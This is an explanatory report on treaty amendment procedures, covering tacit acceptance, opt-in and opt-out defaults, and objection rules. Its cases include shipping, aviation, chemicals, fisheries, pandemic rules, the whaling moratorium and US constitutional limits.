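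This makes the small number of objections hard to interpret. A government may stay silent because it agrees with an amendment, or because its shipowners would have to comply anyway to trade with Rotterdam or Singapore. Tacit acceptance works well in shipping partly because ports can enforce the rules against ships from states that never agreed to them. A treaty with the same procedure but no comparable means of enforcement could get many more objections.

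### Aviation, where states file differences

Civil aviation has relied on silence for longer than shipping has. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) publishes its technical standards as annexes to the 1944 Chicago Convention. Under Article 90, two thirds of the ICAO Council, or 24 of its 36 members, can adopt or amend an annex for all 193 parties. The change takes effect after three months, or longer if the Council chooses, unless a majority of the parties (97 states) register disapproval. No annex is known to have failed this way.

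Article 38 protects individual states. A state that finds it impracticable to follow a standard, or considers a different rule necessary, must notify ICAO of the difference. A state that does not intend to change its own rules to match an amended standard has 60 days from the Council's adoption of the amendment to give notice. The state can limit the difference to one detail and follow the rest of the standard, whereas a SOLAS objection normally applies to an amendment as a whole. ICAO then tells all other states about the difference, so that pilots and airlines know where local practice differs from the standard.

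Filing a difference can lead other states to reject a state's airworthiness certificates and pilot licences, because they have to recognise these only if the requirements for issuing them meet ICAO's minimum standards. A state also cannot file a difference to the rules of the air over the high seas, because Article 12 of the Convention makes ICAO's rules the only ones that apply there. For that airspace, the Council's two-thirds vote comes close to a binding majority rule.

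The weakness of the aviation system is that many states deviate from its standards without reporting it. ICAO's auditors have complained about this for years. A pilot who takes a state's silence to mean compliance may expect a procedure that local controllers do not use.

### The Stockholm Convention, where each party chooses its default

The Stockholm Convention of 2001 restricts persistent organic pollutants, toxic chemicals that break down slowly and build up in living things. It originally covered 12 of them. The parties can add a chemical by a three-quarters vote if they cannot reach consensus. The addition normally binds every party that does not opt out within a year.

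But when a state joins, it may declare that additions will bind it only if it ratifies them. Each party therefore chooses its default before it knows which chemicals the others will want to add. Most of the 186 parties accepted the opt-out rule, but some, including Australia, India and China, made the declaration.

Australia had accepted none of 20 additions, India 8 and China 11, according to the 2023 paper that sorted environmental amendment rules into four families. The parties have added more chemicals since then, including the pesticide chlorpyrifos in 2025. A party under the opt-in rule falls further behind with each addition it doesn't accept, while a party under the opt-out rule is bound by each addition unless it opts out.

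Under an opt-in rule, a state can also lose a vote without being bound by the result. In 2015 India opposed the listing of pentachlorophenol, a wood preservative, and forced the convention's first vote. India lost, but the listing did not bind it.

However, a state that has not accepted an amendment may still agree with it. In July 2025, for example, Australia banned most uses of PFOS, PFOA and PFHxS, three industrial chemicals on the Stockholm list. Silence can therefore make states look more opposed than they are under an opt-in rule, and more willing than they are under an opt-out rule.

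### How much the default matters

In *Treaty Options* (2013), the legal scholar Jean Galbraith measured how states respond to different defaults. She studied reservations (statements by which a state excludes part of a treaty when it joins) and other devices that let states choose how far to commit. Her clearest comparison is of clauses that send disputes about a treaty to the International Court of Justice (ICJ). Some treaties require a state to opt in to the Court's jurisdiction, some expressly let it opt out, and others do not mention opting out but leave room for a reservation.

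| How the treaty presents ICJ jurisdiction | What happens if the state does nothing | Average share of parties that accept |
|---|---|---|
| Express right to opt in | The Court has no jurisdiction | 5 percent |
| Express right to opt out | The Court has jurisdiction | 80 percent |
| No express opt-out, but a reservation is possible | The Court has jurisdiction | 95 percent |

The share of states that accept the Court's jurisdiction differs by up to 90 percentage points between the rows, although the commitment is essentially the same in all three and a government can change its position in any of them with a short written statement. If governments decided only on whether jurisdiction was good for them, the shares should be similar. Silence means acceptance in both of the lower rows, but 20 percent of states refuse jurisdiction where the treaty expressly mentions the right to opt out, four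 times the share where it does not.

The UN climate convention has an opt-in clause of this type. As of 2013, only the Netherlands had used it to accept the Court's jurisdiction, according to Hyvarinen's *Why legal form matters at international climate negotiations*. Hyvarinen called Galbraith's findings convincing but doubted that all of them would apply to the climate talks.

Galbraith also compared human rights treaties that offer an optional commitment through an opt-in clause in the main text with those that put it in an optional protocol, a separate treaty that parties can join. States joined the protocols at much higher rates than they accepted the clauses. For example, about two thirds of the parties to the main treaty on civil and political rights have joined its protocol on complaints by individuals, while about a third of the parties to the convention on racial discrimination have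 accepted its clause on such complaints.

Inertia cannot explain that gap, because a state that does nothing stays out in both cases. Galbraith attributes the gap to salience. A protocol has its own title and list of parties, so it is harder to overlook than an article near the end of a long treaty. Campaigners probably also find it easier to ask states to join a protocol.

### Agreement, inertia or selection?

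Galbraith argues that these patterns contradict rational choice theory, in which states weigh advantages and disadvantages, but fit the finding in behavioural economics that people tend to stay with the default option. A ministry can do the same even when its officials all reason well. Inaction is usually safer for the official responsible. Filing an objection takes time, may require several departments to agree, and draws attention to the government if it turns out to be a mistake.

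But negotiators choose which clause to use, and they may choose an opt-in when they know that many governments would refuse the Court and an opt-out when they expect little resistance. Opt-ins are common in environmental treaties, while several treaties against terrorism and corruption have an opt-out. Some of the 75-point gap could therefore reflect the subjects of the treaties and the governments that joined them, rather than the wording.

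How much the choice of wording reflects the parties' willingness depends on what negotiators know. A contribution to the international law blog Opinio Juris (2015) raised the question of whether negotiators understand the effects of the defaults they write, or are aware of their own biases. If they understand those effects, selection is a serious problem for Galbraith's comparison. If they mostly copy clauses from earlier treaties, the wording reflects the parties' willingness less, and the comparison comes closer to an experiment.

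The same problem is clearer in the Stockholm figures. Australia, India and China chose the opt-in rule, so they may already have been warier of new listings. Their record therefore cannot show how many additions they would have accepted under the opt-out rule. But Australia's domestic bans suggest that not all of the gap comes from opposition.

Galbraith's percentages should not be applied directly to amendments. A state decides about ICJ jurisdiction once, when it joins a treaty and its lawyers are already reading the text. Few states ever face a case under such a clause, so accepting one carelessly carries little risk. An amendment arrives years later, possibly when nobody is paying attention, which should make states more likely to stay with the default. But if an amendment would cost an industry a lot of money, the industry will usually warn its government before the deadline. The default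 probably matters most for amendments that few people in a country care about, and for governments with too few officials to read everything.

Silence shows that a government did not mind enough to object, or did not notice. It is weaker evidence that the government agrees, and states' unreported departures from aviation standards are a reason not to treat it as a promise to comply. Silence is better evidence of agreement in shipping, where governments usually adopt amendments by consensus and then have a year or more to object. Even there, a state that sent nobody to the committee and filed nothing afterwards may never have considered the amendment.

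### Objections that need a reason

SOLAS lets a state object for any reason. That would be dangerous in a fishery, where one fleet that ignores a catch limit can take the fish that others have left. The South Pacific Regional Fisheries Management Organisation (SPRFMO), which manages fishing on the high seas, therefore restricts objections. Its main concern is Chilean jack mackerel, whose annual catch peaked at five million tonnes in 1995 and then collapsed. SPRFMO's first catch limit for the whole stock, in 2013, was 438,000 tonnes.

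Under Article 17 of the SPRFMO convention, a member has 60 days after notification to object to a commission decision. It can object only on the grounds that the decision unjustifiably discriminates against it or conflicts with the convention or the international law of the sea. It must also adopt an alternative measure that is equivalent in effect. A panel of three then reviews the objection. The objecting state appoints one panellist, the chair of the commission appoints another, and the two sides agree on the third.

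Ecuador used this procedure in 2018. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Findings and Recommendations of the Review Panel* (2018) sets out the background. Ecuador missed the commission's January 2017 meeting, citing the effects of an earthquake, and asked by letter for a larger share of the mackerel. The commission gave it 0.2391 percent of the total catch and fixed all the shares until 2021. Ecuador did not object. A year later it asked for 1.13 percent, or 6,500 tonnes. The other members had not expected to reopen the shares. They outvoted Ecuador on 3 February 2018, and Ecuador objected on 28 March.

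Several members argued that Ecuador had objected too late, because its real complaint was about the 2017 decision. The panel disagreed, because the commission had adopted a new measure in 2018 after considering and rejecting Ecuador's proposal, and Ecuador was entitled to object to that measure. Ecuador could therefore still challenge the same shares in 2018, even though it had stayed silent in 2017. This protects a state that missed a deadline for good reasons, but it also makes a multi-year agreement less secure for the other members.

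Ecuador then lost on both permitted grounds. On the first, it claimed that the commission had allocated the fish only by past catches, which disadvantages developing countries that are still building a fleet. The panel agreed that developing countries' interests deserved serious attention, but held that the commission has wide discretion over shares and that a challenger needs compelling evidence. Ecuador had received 1,100 tonnes in 2015 with no history of fishing for mackerel on the high seas, so past catches could not have been the only criterion.

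On discrimination, the panel found that the commission had considered Ecuador's requests even though both arrived late. Ecuador's status as a developing country was not enough to show discrimination, since many members with larger shares were also developing countries. But the panel added that not raising Ecuador's share over a longer period might become discriminatory if there was no other good reason for it.

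The panel also had to examine Ecuador's alternative measure, a larger catch for itself. Ecuador said the extra fish could come from a reserve, the difference between the limit for the whole stock and the limit for the area where the commission's measure applied. Chile replied that there was no such reserve, and that the commission could not allocate fish in a coastal state's own waters without that state's consent. The panel did not accept the larger catch as equivalent to the commission's measure. It issued its findings on 5 June, 41 days after its appointment and early enough to affect that year's fishing.

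Russia had done better in 2013, when it objected because the commission had given it no share of the mackerel catch. The panel in that case found that the decision discriminated against Russia, but did not suggest that the commission had acted in bad faith. It still did not let Russia take the catch it had set for itself. It recommended that Russia fish only from what the other members were likely to leave uncaught, so the objection changed how the total limit was shared but did not raise it.

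SPRFMO's *Article 17* page lists one other objection, by Russia in 2023. Three objections in about a decade may mean that having to give reasons and adopt an equivalent measure discourages weak claims, or that a commission of some 15 members settles most disputes before anyone objects. The procedure is stricter on the objecting state than the one in SOLAS, but more lenient than the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, where an objection only sends the matter to a vote. A state can escape a majority decision if it persuades independent reviewers that the decision treats it unfairly, but it must still adopt an equivalent conservation measure.

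## What happened when governments fought such rules?

Governments have fought treaty amendments before adoption, during the objection period and for decades afterwards. Opponents of a carbon price on shipping stopped the vote to adopt it. The US and eight other states rejected new pandemic rules. Four governments objected to a ban on commercial whaling in 1982. One of them, Japan, gave up its objection under American pressure and left the treaty 33 years after that.

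All three treaties had an opt-out rule, but on different terms.

| | Shipping: MARPOL annexes | Health: International Health Regulations | Whaling: the Schedule to the 1946 convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote needed for adoption | Two thirds of parties present and voting | Simple majority of the World Health Assembly | Three quarters of members voting |
| Time to object | At least 10 months | 10 months (18 under the older rule) | 90 days, and longer once one state objects |
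| Effect of an objection | The state counts as a non-party for that amendment | The state stays under the earlier version | The state is exempt until it withdraws the objection |
| States that objected | None, because the vote never took place | 4 to the 2022 amendments, 9 to those of 2024 | 4 |

### A carbon price for ships

The International Maritime Organization's Net-Zero Framework is a set of draft amendments to Annex VI of MARPOL, which covers air pollution. It would limit the greenhouse gases that a ship's fuel produces per unit of energy, and tighten the limits between 2028 and 2035. Ships that exceeded the limits would have to buy "remedial units", at a price that depended on the size of the excess. The money would go into a fund, partly to help developing countries clean up their shipping. The framework would apply to ships of more than 5,000 gross tonnage, which produce over 85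 percent of the sector's emissions, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026).

On 11 April 2025 the IMO's Marine Environment Protection Committee approved the draft by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions. The US had already walked out of the talks. Approval only allowed the IMO to circulate the text. Adoption required two thirds of the Annex VI parties present and voting at an extraordinary session in October. Supporters had won 80 percent of the votes cast in April, so they had reason to be confident. If adopted, the rules would have entered into force in March 2027 through tacit acceptance.

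The US spent the following months trying to prevent adoption. It threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that backed the fee, as WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026) reports. The day before the vote, President Trump called the framework a tax and said the US would "not adhere to it any way, shape, or form".

The US complained that the charge would raise prices for American consumers. It could have let the others adopt the framework and then objected, but that would have done little to prevent the price increases, so it had to stop the rules for everyone. Foreign ships carry most American imports, and their flag states might have accepted the rules. American ships would also still have had to comply in the ports of accepting states.

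The session ended on 17 October without a vote on the framework. Singapore's delegation proposed a delay and Saudi Arabia put it to a vote, according to Ship & Bunker's *IMO's MEPC Meeting Votes to Delay Adoption of Net-Zero Framework*. The committee voted 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, to adjourn for a year. A motion to adjourn needs only a simple majority, so opponents needed fewer votes to stop the process than supporters needed to adopt the framework.

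Supporters would probably have lost a vote on adoption too. If the same 106 delegations had divided in the same way, the framework would have received 49 of the 71 votes it needed. This estimate is rough because some governments may have voted for the delay to get more time, and some voters were not parties to Annex VI. But Atchison (2025), in *IMO*, reported that during the week neither side seemed to have a winning majority.

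As a fallback, opponents pushed to require explicit rather than tacit acceptance for this amendment, which Article 16 of MARPOL allows the committee to do when it adopts a change to an annex. The amendment would then have needed acceptance by two thirds of the parties, together holding at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. Annex VI has about 108 parties, so 36 of them could have blocked the framework under tacit acceptance by objecting in writing. If explicit acceptance had been required, 37 could have blocked it by doing nothing, even if they had voted for it. Large shipping registers such as Liberia and Panama would also have mattered more, because if they didn't accept, supporters would have had to find half of the world's tonnage elsewhere.

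The adjournment also delayed changes that few states opposed. Seas At Risk's *A year's delay for shipping's decarbonisation* (2025) says the session was due to adopt a new emission control area in the North Atlantic, where ships would have to burn cleaner fuel. The committee adopted it the following spring, and it will enter into force on 1 September 2027, according to inforMARE's *The vote on the IMO's Net-Zero Framework is postponed again* (2026).

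### A year of talks on the same draft

In March 2026 the US asked the IMO to end consideration of the framework. National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026) describes a softer position among oil-producing states, including Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United Arab Emirates, which wanted any framework to be adopted by consensus. MARPOL requires only a two-thirds majority. If the other parties agreed, each oil producer would gain a veto that the treaty does not give it.

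Support recovered somewhat at the committee's spring session. Ship & Bunker's *MEPC 84* reports a count by University College London researchers in which 59 states, only 54 percent of the 110 counted, wanted to keep working from the approved text and 51 wanted to reopen it. Since October, five states had returned to the framework and ten had moved from abstention to support, while two had gone the other way. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* (2026) reports that in September observers thought at least two thirds of states supported central collection of the charge. That estimate came from closed meetings where states did not have to vote.

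At the working group in late November, several delegations made a new legal argument that Annex VI does not cover any scheme with compulsory payments, as Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reported. If that were right, the parties could not use the quick procedure for annexes. The IMO had reserved 4 December for resuming the adjourned session, but on 30 November it gave that day to the regular committee, so the vote could not take place in 2026.

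The committee instead approved an outline for further talks that weakens the framework. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) explains that the outline replaces the two sets of emission limits with one, which would split into two on a date governments have not chosen. The outline also lets shipowners invest in clean shipping projects instead of paying into the fund, an idea from a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq. The measures would begin in 2029 at the earliest, two years later than planned. The framework is not yet binding, and governments will resume talks in April 2027.

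The states that wanted the rule have also started to consider other options. Tuvalu's minister Simon Kofe said after the December meeting that his country might take its case to the International Court of Justice. Tuvalu and other island states had already given up their first choice, a flat levy on all emissions, to reach the 2025 deal.

It is hard to say how much difference the American threats made. Governments had their own worries about fuel prices, and the oil producers did not need persuading. But supporters lost their large majority within six months, after the US threatened them, and some states rejoined them in the spring, when they did not face a deciding vote. This suggests that fear of retaliation influenced at least a few governments.

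### New rules for pandemics

The International Health Regulations (IHR) require states to detect and report dangerous outbreaks, and they limit the travel and trade restrictions that states may impose in response. The World Health Assembly can amend the regulations by a simple majority. Under Article 22 of the WHO Constitution, an amendment binds every member that does not notify the WHO of a rejection or reservation in time. A state that rejects an amendment stays under the earlier rules, while a state that enters a reservation can exclude just one part of it.

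The 2005 version of the International Health Regulations gave states 18 months to reject an amendment, and 24 months before it took effect. In 2022, after the COVID-19 pandemic had shown the harm slow rule-making could do, the US proposed shortening both periods, and the Assembly agreed to cut them to 10 and 12 months. The old timetable still applied to this change. According to the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), the Assembly adopted it on 28 May 2022 and it entered into force on 31 May 2024.

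Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia rejected the shorter periods. New Zealand's new government took office days before the deadline and used the opt-out to avoid inheriting a decision. Its coalition parties had agreed to do this so that they would have time to test the amendments against the national interest.

The Assembly adopted a much larger set of amendments by consensus on 1 June 2024. They define a "pandemic emergency", a new, higher level of alert, and require each state to set up a national authority for the Regulations. They also create a financing mechanism and a committee of the parties to oversee implementation. The WHO notified states of the amendments on 19 September 2024. Ministers told the UK Parliament that, under the new timetable, states had until 19 July 2025 to reject them or make reservations.

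The US rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline. *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), a statement by the US health department (HHS), claims that the amendments would let the WHO order lockdowns and travel restrictions, that their wording is vague, and that the Assembly adopted them in a rush, without enough debate.

The claim about lockdowns is wrong. The Regulations define the WHO's recommendations as non-binding advice, and the 2024 amendments kept that definition. Some governments had proposed making recommendations binding, but the negotiators dropped the idea. The complaint about haste is stronger. The Regulations require the WHO to send out the text of a proposed amendment at least four months before the Assembly considers it, and governments were still negotiating the final wording during the Assembly itself.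 The WHO replied that it had circulated the original proposals more than a year earlier. The US delegation had joined the consensus in June 2024, under President Biden, and did not use its chance to stop the vote.

The US was thus rejecting amendments that an earlier American government had helped to write, within a deadline that that earlier government had asked to shorten. Under the old timetable, the US would have had until March 2026. A 10-month period is shorter than the term of almost any government, but power can still change hands during it, as happened here. A shorter period helps a government that agreed to an amendment and disadvantages its successor, which may take office too late to object.

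Shideed and Barragán Montes, in *Update from the World Health Organization*, a presentation by two WHO officials, give the position after Palestine joined the Regulations in December 2025:

| Version of the Regulations | Parties | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| With the 2014, 2022 and 2024 amendments | 184 | All the others |
| With the 2014 and 2022 amendments | 9 | Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, Czech Republic, Israel, Italy, Philippines, United States |
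| With the 2014 amendment only | 4 | Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Slovakia |

Canada has since accepted the 2024 amendments, so a rejection does not always mean lasting opposition. It can also give a government time to finish its procedures at home, since ten months leaves little room for them. Germany, for example, had to pass a law before it could approve the amendments, according to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Bundestag adopts amendment of the International Health Regulations*.

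The four states in the last row had rejected the shorter deadlines, but not necessarily the 2024 amendments. Because the old deadlines still applied to them, they had until 19 March 2026 to reject the 2024 amendments, which would otherwise bind them from 19 September 2026. Rejecting the change to the amendment procedure thus gave them eight more months to decide on the 2024 amendments.

The US faced this decision even though it was leaving the WHO. It had announced its withdrawal in January 2025 but had to wait a year, and the amendments took effect before that year was over. The health department acknowledged in its statement that they would bind the US despite its withdrawal unless it rejected them. States outside the WHO, such as Liechtenstein, can also be parties to the Regulations, so the earlier version still appears to bind the US, even though it left the WHO on 22 January 2026, according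 to CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026).

Even the US withdrawal from the WHO is disputed. When the US joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on a year's notice if it paid what it owed for the current financial year. Just Security's *Has the U.S. Actually Withdrawn from the World Health Organization?* (2026) argues that payment is a condition of leaving, so the US remains a member while its dues are unpaid. In May 2026 other members agreed to suspend American voting rights from May 2027 if the debt remains, according to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA's Voting Rights, Retains Iran's*. Argentina reserved no such right. According to the WHO's *Member States establish joint process to support reforms of global health architecture*, the Assembly took note of Argentina's withdrawal notice and decided that no further action was desirable for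 the time being. Both governments got a clearer legal position from rejecting an amendment than from trying to leave the organisation.

### The whaling moratorium

The International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling (1946) has a Schedule, a kind of annex, that contains the catch limits. The International Whaling Commission, in which every party has one vote, can amend the Schedule with three quarters of the votes cast. Members then have 90 days to object. If one does, the amendment takes effect for no one for another 90 days, so that the others can reconsider. The delay matters because a government may accept a limit on its own whalers only if its rivals accept it too.

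On 23 July 1982 the Commission voted 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. Brazil, Iceland, Japan, Norway, Peru, South Korea and the Soviet Union voted against. Abstentions didn't count, so the supporters needed 24 of the 32 votes and had one to spare. The Commission's membership had more than doubled since the late 1970s, and most of the new members had no whaling industry. A qualified majority protects a minority only as long as the membership stays roughly the same, because if any state can join, the other side can recruit new members.

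Japan and Norway objected to both the ban and its legal basis. Article V of the convention requires amendments to the Schedule to be based on scientific findings and to consider the whaling industry's interests. The Commission's Scientific Committee had not recommended a ban on all stocks, and the whaling states argued that some, such as minke whales, were plentiful enough to hunt. Supporters replied that the data were too poor to set safe limits for any stock. They promised a full assessment by 1990, after which the Commission would consider other limits.

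Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected, though Peru withdrew its objection in 1983. Iceland had voted against the ban, but its parliament decided by 29 votes to 28 not to object, a decision that took a long time to undo.

### How Japan lost its objection

Under the convention, Japan could keep its objection indefinitely, but two American laws exposed it to penalties for doing so. Both apply once the Secretary of Commerce certifies that a country's nationals are weakening an international conservation programme. The Pelly Amendment of 1971 then lets the president restrict fish imports from that country, and the Packwood-Magnuson Amendment of 1979 requires the US to cut the country's fishing allocation in American waters by at least half.

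Japan's fleets were then catching roughly a million tonnes of fish a year in American waters, mostly off Alaska, and this catch was worth many times as much as whaling. In November 1984 the two governments agreed that Japan would end commercial whaling by 1988 and the US would not certify it in the meantime. Conservation groups sued to force certification and won in the lower courts. In June 1986 the US Supreme Court ruled five to four, in *Japan Whaling Association v. American Cetacean Society*, that the Secretary was free to make the deal. Japan withdrew its objection within days, and the withdrawal took effect in stages from May 1987.

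Neither country got what it had bargained for. The American fishing fleet was expanding into the same waters, and by 1988 Japan's allocation had shrunk to almost nothing. The US withheld the remainder that year because Japan had begun hunting in the Antarctic under Article VIII of the convention, which lets governments issue permits to kill whales for research despite the moratorium. Japan killed more than 10,000 Antarctic minke whales under such permits before the International Court of Justice ruled in 2014, by twelve votes to four, that the programme then running was not for purposes of scientific research. Japan ended that programme and started a smaller one the next year.

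Norway kept its objection. The US certified Norway too, in 1986, and Norway suspended commercial hunting after the 1987 season. It resumed in 1993 and the US certified it again, but President Clinton chose not to impose sanctions. Norway was less exposed to sanctions than Japan because it had no large fishing fleet in American waters. It now takes around 400 to 600 minke whales a year under limits it sets itself, and remains a member of the Commission in good standing.

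Iceland failed to object to the moratorium but later secured an exemption by leaving the Commission and rejoining with a reservation. It left in 1992 and applied to return in 2001. The Commission twice refused to accept the reservation, then readmitted Iceland in October 2002 by 19 votes to 18. More than a dozen governments protested against the reservation. Iceland promised not to resume commercial whaling before 2006, and resumed it in October of that year. If a treaty lets states rejoin on such terms, a state that misses the deadline for objecting can still opt out later.

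Japan stayed for another three decades and tried to change the majority instead by encouraging sympathetic states to join. Critics accused it of buying their votes with aid. In 2006 its side passed, by 33 votes to 32, a declaration that the moratorium was no longer necessary. The declaration had no legal effect, because lifting the moratorium requires a three-quarters majority, just as adopting it did.

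In September 2018 Japan proposed allowing commercial hunting of plentiful whale stocks and lowering the majority needed to amend the Schedule. The proposal received 27 votes in favour and 41 against, when a change to the Schedule would have needed 51 in favour. On 26 December Japan announced that it would leave the convention, which allows a member to withdraw on 30 June if it gives notice by 1 January. Japan left on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling the next day.

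Japan's exit may have reduced the number of whales it killed. It stopped hunting in the Antarctic and now hunts only in its own waters. Its last research programmes allowed 637 whales a year, while its commercial quota for 2020 was 383. But the Commission no longer has authority over that quota.

### Whether the opt-outs held the treaties together

Norway and Russia, which kept their objections to the moratorium, are still members of the Whaling Commission. Iceland, which had not objected, left in 1992 and returned only with a reservation. Japan, which gave up its objection, left in 2019. This pattern supports the usual defence of opt-outs, that a state which can refuse one rule has less reason to leave the treaty. But four states are too few to prove it, and Japan also faced stronger opposition because it hunted in distant waters that many people regard as a sanctuary.

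The drawback was that the ban at first did not cover the states it was meant for. It bound 33 of the 37 members that took part in the 1982 vote, but not Japan or the Soviet Union, which took most of the world's commercial whale catch. Pressure, along with a shrinking market for whale products, brought them in. The catch then fell from over 10,000 whales a year to around 2,000 or fewer, including those taken for research. The number of parties that an amendment binds can therefore be a poor measure of its effect.

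The opt-out did less harm in the health case. More than nine in ten parties accepted the 2024 amendments, and the rest must still report outbreaks. No government had to leave to refuse the amendments. The absence of the US, for decades the WHO's largest funder, could weaken the new financing mechanism, but the US had stopped its payments for other reasons. A state that rejects a definition of "pandemic emergency" also does much less damage to other states than a whaling fleet that keeps hunting a shared stock.

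The shipping case shows that opt-outs satisfy states that object to being bound by a rule, but not states that object to its effects. The US objected to the effects, as did the Gulf states, which sell oil and therefore cared about the fuel that other countries' ships would burn.

### Substance, procedure and pressure

Objecting governments mostly cared about substance, and turned to procedure when it could help them. Saudi Arabia had no general objection to adjournment rules or tacit acceptance, and neither it nor the US had tried to end tacit acceptance for rules on lifeboats or ballast water. Japan argued that the Commission had exceeded its powers because the moratorium lacked a scientific basis, but Japan also wanted to hunt whales. The clearest procedural objection was the rejection of the 2022 health amendments, which changed little except the deadlines, but only four of nearly 200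 states objected.

The procedural arguments may still be sincere and correct. A state that loses on substance has the strongest motive to look for a procedural defect, and it sometimes finds one. The convention does require scientific findings, and governments did settle the health amendments at the last minute. When negotiators follow their own rules closely, opponents have fewer arguments that might persuade the undecided. Whether the amendments also let governments bypass their parliaments is a separate constitutional question.

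The right to object was most useful to states that could withstand pressure from other states. Japan gave up a valid objection because the US could take away something more valuable, while Norway, which had the same right, kept its objection. The US rejected the health amendments in 2025 with a press release and a formal notice, and no other state threatened to punish it. All of this was lawful under the treaties, which protect an objecting state against the majority but not against a single powerful state acting outside them.

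In the 1980s the US used its economic power to make an objecting state accept a conservation rule that most parties wanted. In 2025 it threatened the majority to stop a rule before any state had to object. A smaller state could have voted for the framework, abstained or voted to delay, and its vote would have counted as much as the American one, but it risked US retaliation if it supported the framework.

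## What are the legal objections, and what answers have they met?

The main objection in domestic law is that foreign governments, or a country's own ministers, can change the country's obligations without its legislature's approval. Courts have often answered by separating the question of whether the change binds the country towards other states from the question of whether anyone can enforce it at home. In international law, objecting states argue that a treaty body exceeded its powers, or that the change destroyed the bargain they had accepted. These arguments have seldom won, partly because few reach a court.

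### The Senate's conditions on chemical weapons

Under the US Constitution, two thirds of the senators present must approve a treaty before the president can ratify it. An amendment to the main text of the Chemical Weapons Convention can bind a party that abstained, so the United States could become bound by an amendment that the Senate had not approved. The U.S. Senate (1997) therefore approved the convention on the condition that an American representative attend every Amendment Conference and vote "either affirmative or negative" on every proposed amendment, and that the president submit any adopted amendment to the Senate.

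| What the US does at the conference | What happens to the amendment | What the Senate can do |
|---|---|---|
| Votes no | It fails for every party | Nothing further to decide |
| Votes yes | It cannot enter into force until the US ratifies it | Block it for every party by refusing consent |
| Abstains or stays away | It can enter into force once the states that voted yes have ratified it | Nothing, although the amendment binds the US |

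The condition rules out the third row. It needed no agreement from other parties because it only governs how American delegates use rights that the treaty already gives them. *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's hearing record, shows the condition as number 7 on a list from Jesse Helms, the committee's chairman and a leading opponent of the treaty.

President Clinton promised to implement all 28 of the Senate's conditions but did not concede that the Senate could direct American diplomacy. In a statement published by the Acronym Institute, he said that a condition could not change how the Constitution divides authority. A later president might therefore claim the right to let a delegate abstain. Nobody has tested this, because the parties have never held an Amendment Conference.

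The condition also leaves a gap because it applies only to Amendment Conferences. Changes to the annexes go through the Executive Council and, if a party objects, the regular Conference. The Novichok listings took effect for the US in 2020 by that route. For the chemicals on Schedule 1, the Senate required only that the president certify each January that the limits are not significantly harming the legitimate business of American chemical, biotechnology and pharmaceutical firms.

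### A pesticide case in Washington

American judges came close to ruling on the objection in a dispute about methyl bromide, a gas that farmers use to fumigate soil. The Montreal Protocol banned it in developed countries from 2005, except for uses that the parties agreed were critical. In March 2004 the parties allowed the US 8,942 tonnes for 16 categories of use. Of this, 7,659 tonnes could be newly produced, and the rest had to come from existing stocks. The parties also agreed that each country should take its stocks into account before authorising more.

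The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) authorised the full 7,659 tonnes, although American stocks appeared to be at least as large as the year's allowance. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued, arguing that the Clean Air Act required the EPA to follow the Protocol and therefore the parties' decisions under it.

The group lost. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that the parties' decisions were not "law" under the Act and that federal courts could not enforce them. If the decisions were law, the judges reasoned, Congress had either handed lawmaking power to an international body or allowed treaty amendments without the president's signature or the Senate's approval. They avoided that constitutional problem by reading the Protocol as an "agreement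 to agree", whose results were political commitments. By comparison, they said, if representatives of the parties to a fuel-saving treaty later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, nobody would think that American law had changed.

The ruling is narrow. The parties had adopted the decisions by consensus, so the US had not been outvoted. Both sides also accepted that the decisions were not "adjustments", the changes that a double majority can make binding on every party. Congress had expressly included adjustments in its statutory definition of the Protocol, but the court did not have to decide whether that was constitutional. Judge Edwards stressed in a separate opinion that the holding was "precise and limited".

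The court also did not release the US from its obligations to other governments. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention, a state cannot use its domestic law to justify breaking a treaty. The US has signed but not ratified the Convention, though it treats much of it as customary law. Other parties could still have complained about the American stocks through the Protocol's non-compliance procedure, but none did.

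The Supreme Court made the same distinction in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). The International Court of Justice had ruled that the US had violated the right of 51 Mexicans to consular help and must review their convictions. Justia's *Treaties as Law of the Land* explains that a treaty commitment becomes domestic law only if Congress passes a statute to implement it or the treaty itself shows that it was meant to apply directly. A memorandum from the president could not make the ruling binding on Texas. But the Court's summary of its decision, which FindLaw reprints, adds that Congress is "up to the task" of implementing such obligations when it wants to.

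### Bradley, Swaine and the delegation debate

American scholars discuss majority amendment as a form of "international delegation". *The Concept of International Delegation* (Bradley and Kelley 2008) defines this as a grant of authority by two or more states to an international body, such as a conference of the parties. It excludes ordinary treaty negotiations, because a draft treaty represents only the views of the states that endorse it. A binding majority rule clearly delegates power under this definition, but an opt-in rule delegates little more than the power to propose a text.

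Curtis Bradley argued in 2003 that American courts should presume that such decisions have no domestic force until Congress acts. Edward Swaine, another law professor, agreed a year later that international delegation differs from ordinary lawmaking. One country cannot easily control a body that answers to many, and it may struggle to take back the power it delegated. But Swaine also saw a constitutional benefit, because international bodies can help restrain the national government, as American federalism does by dividing power.

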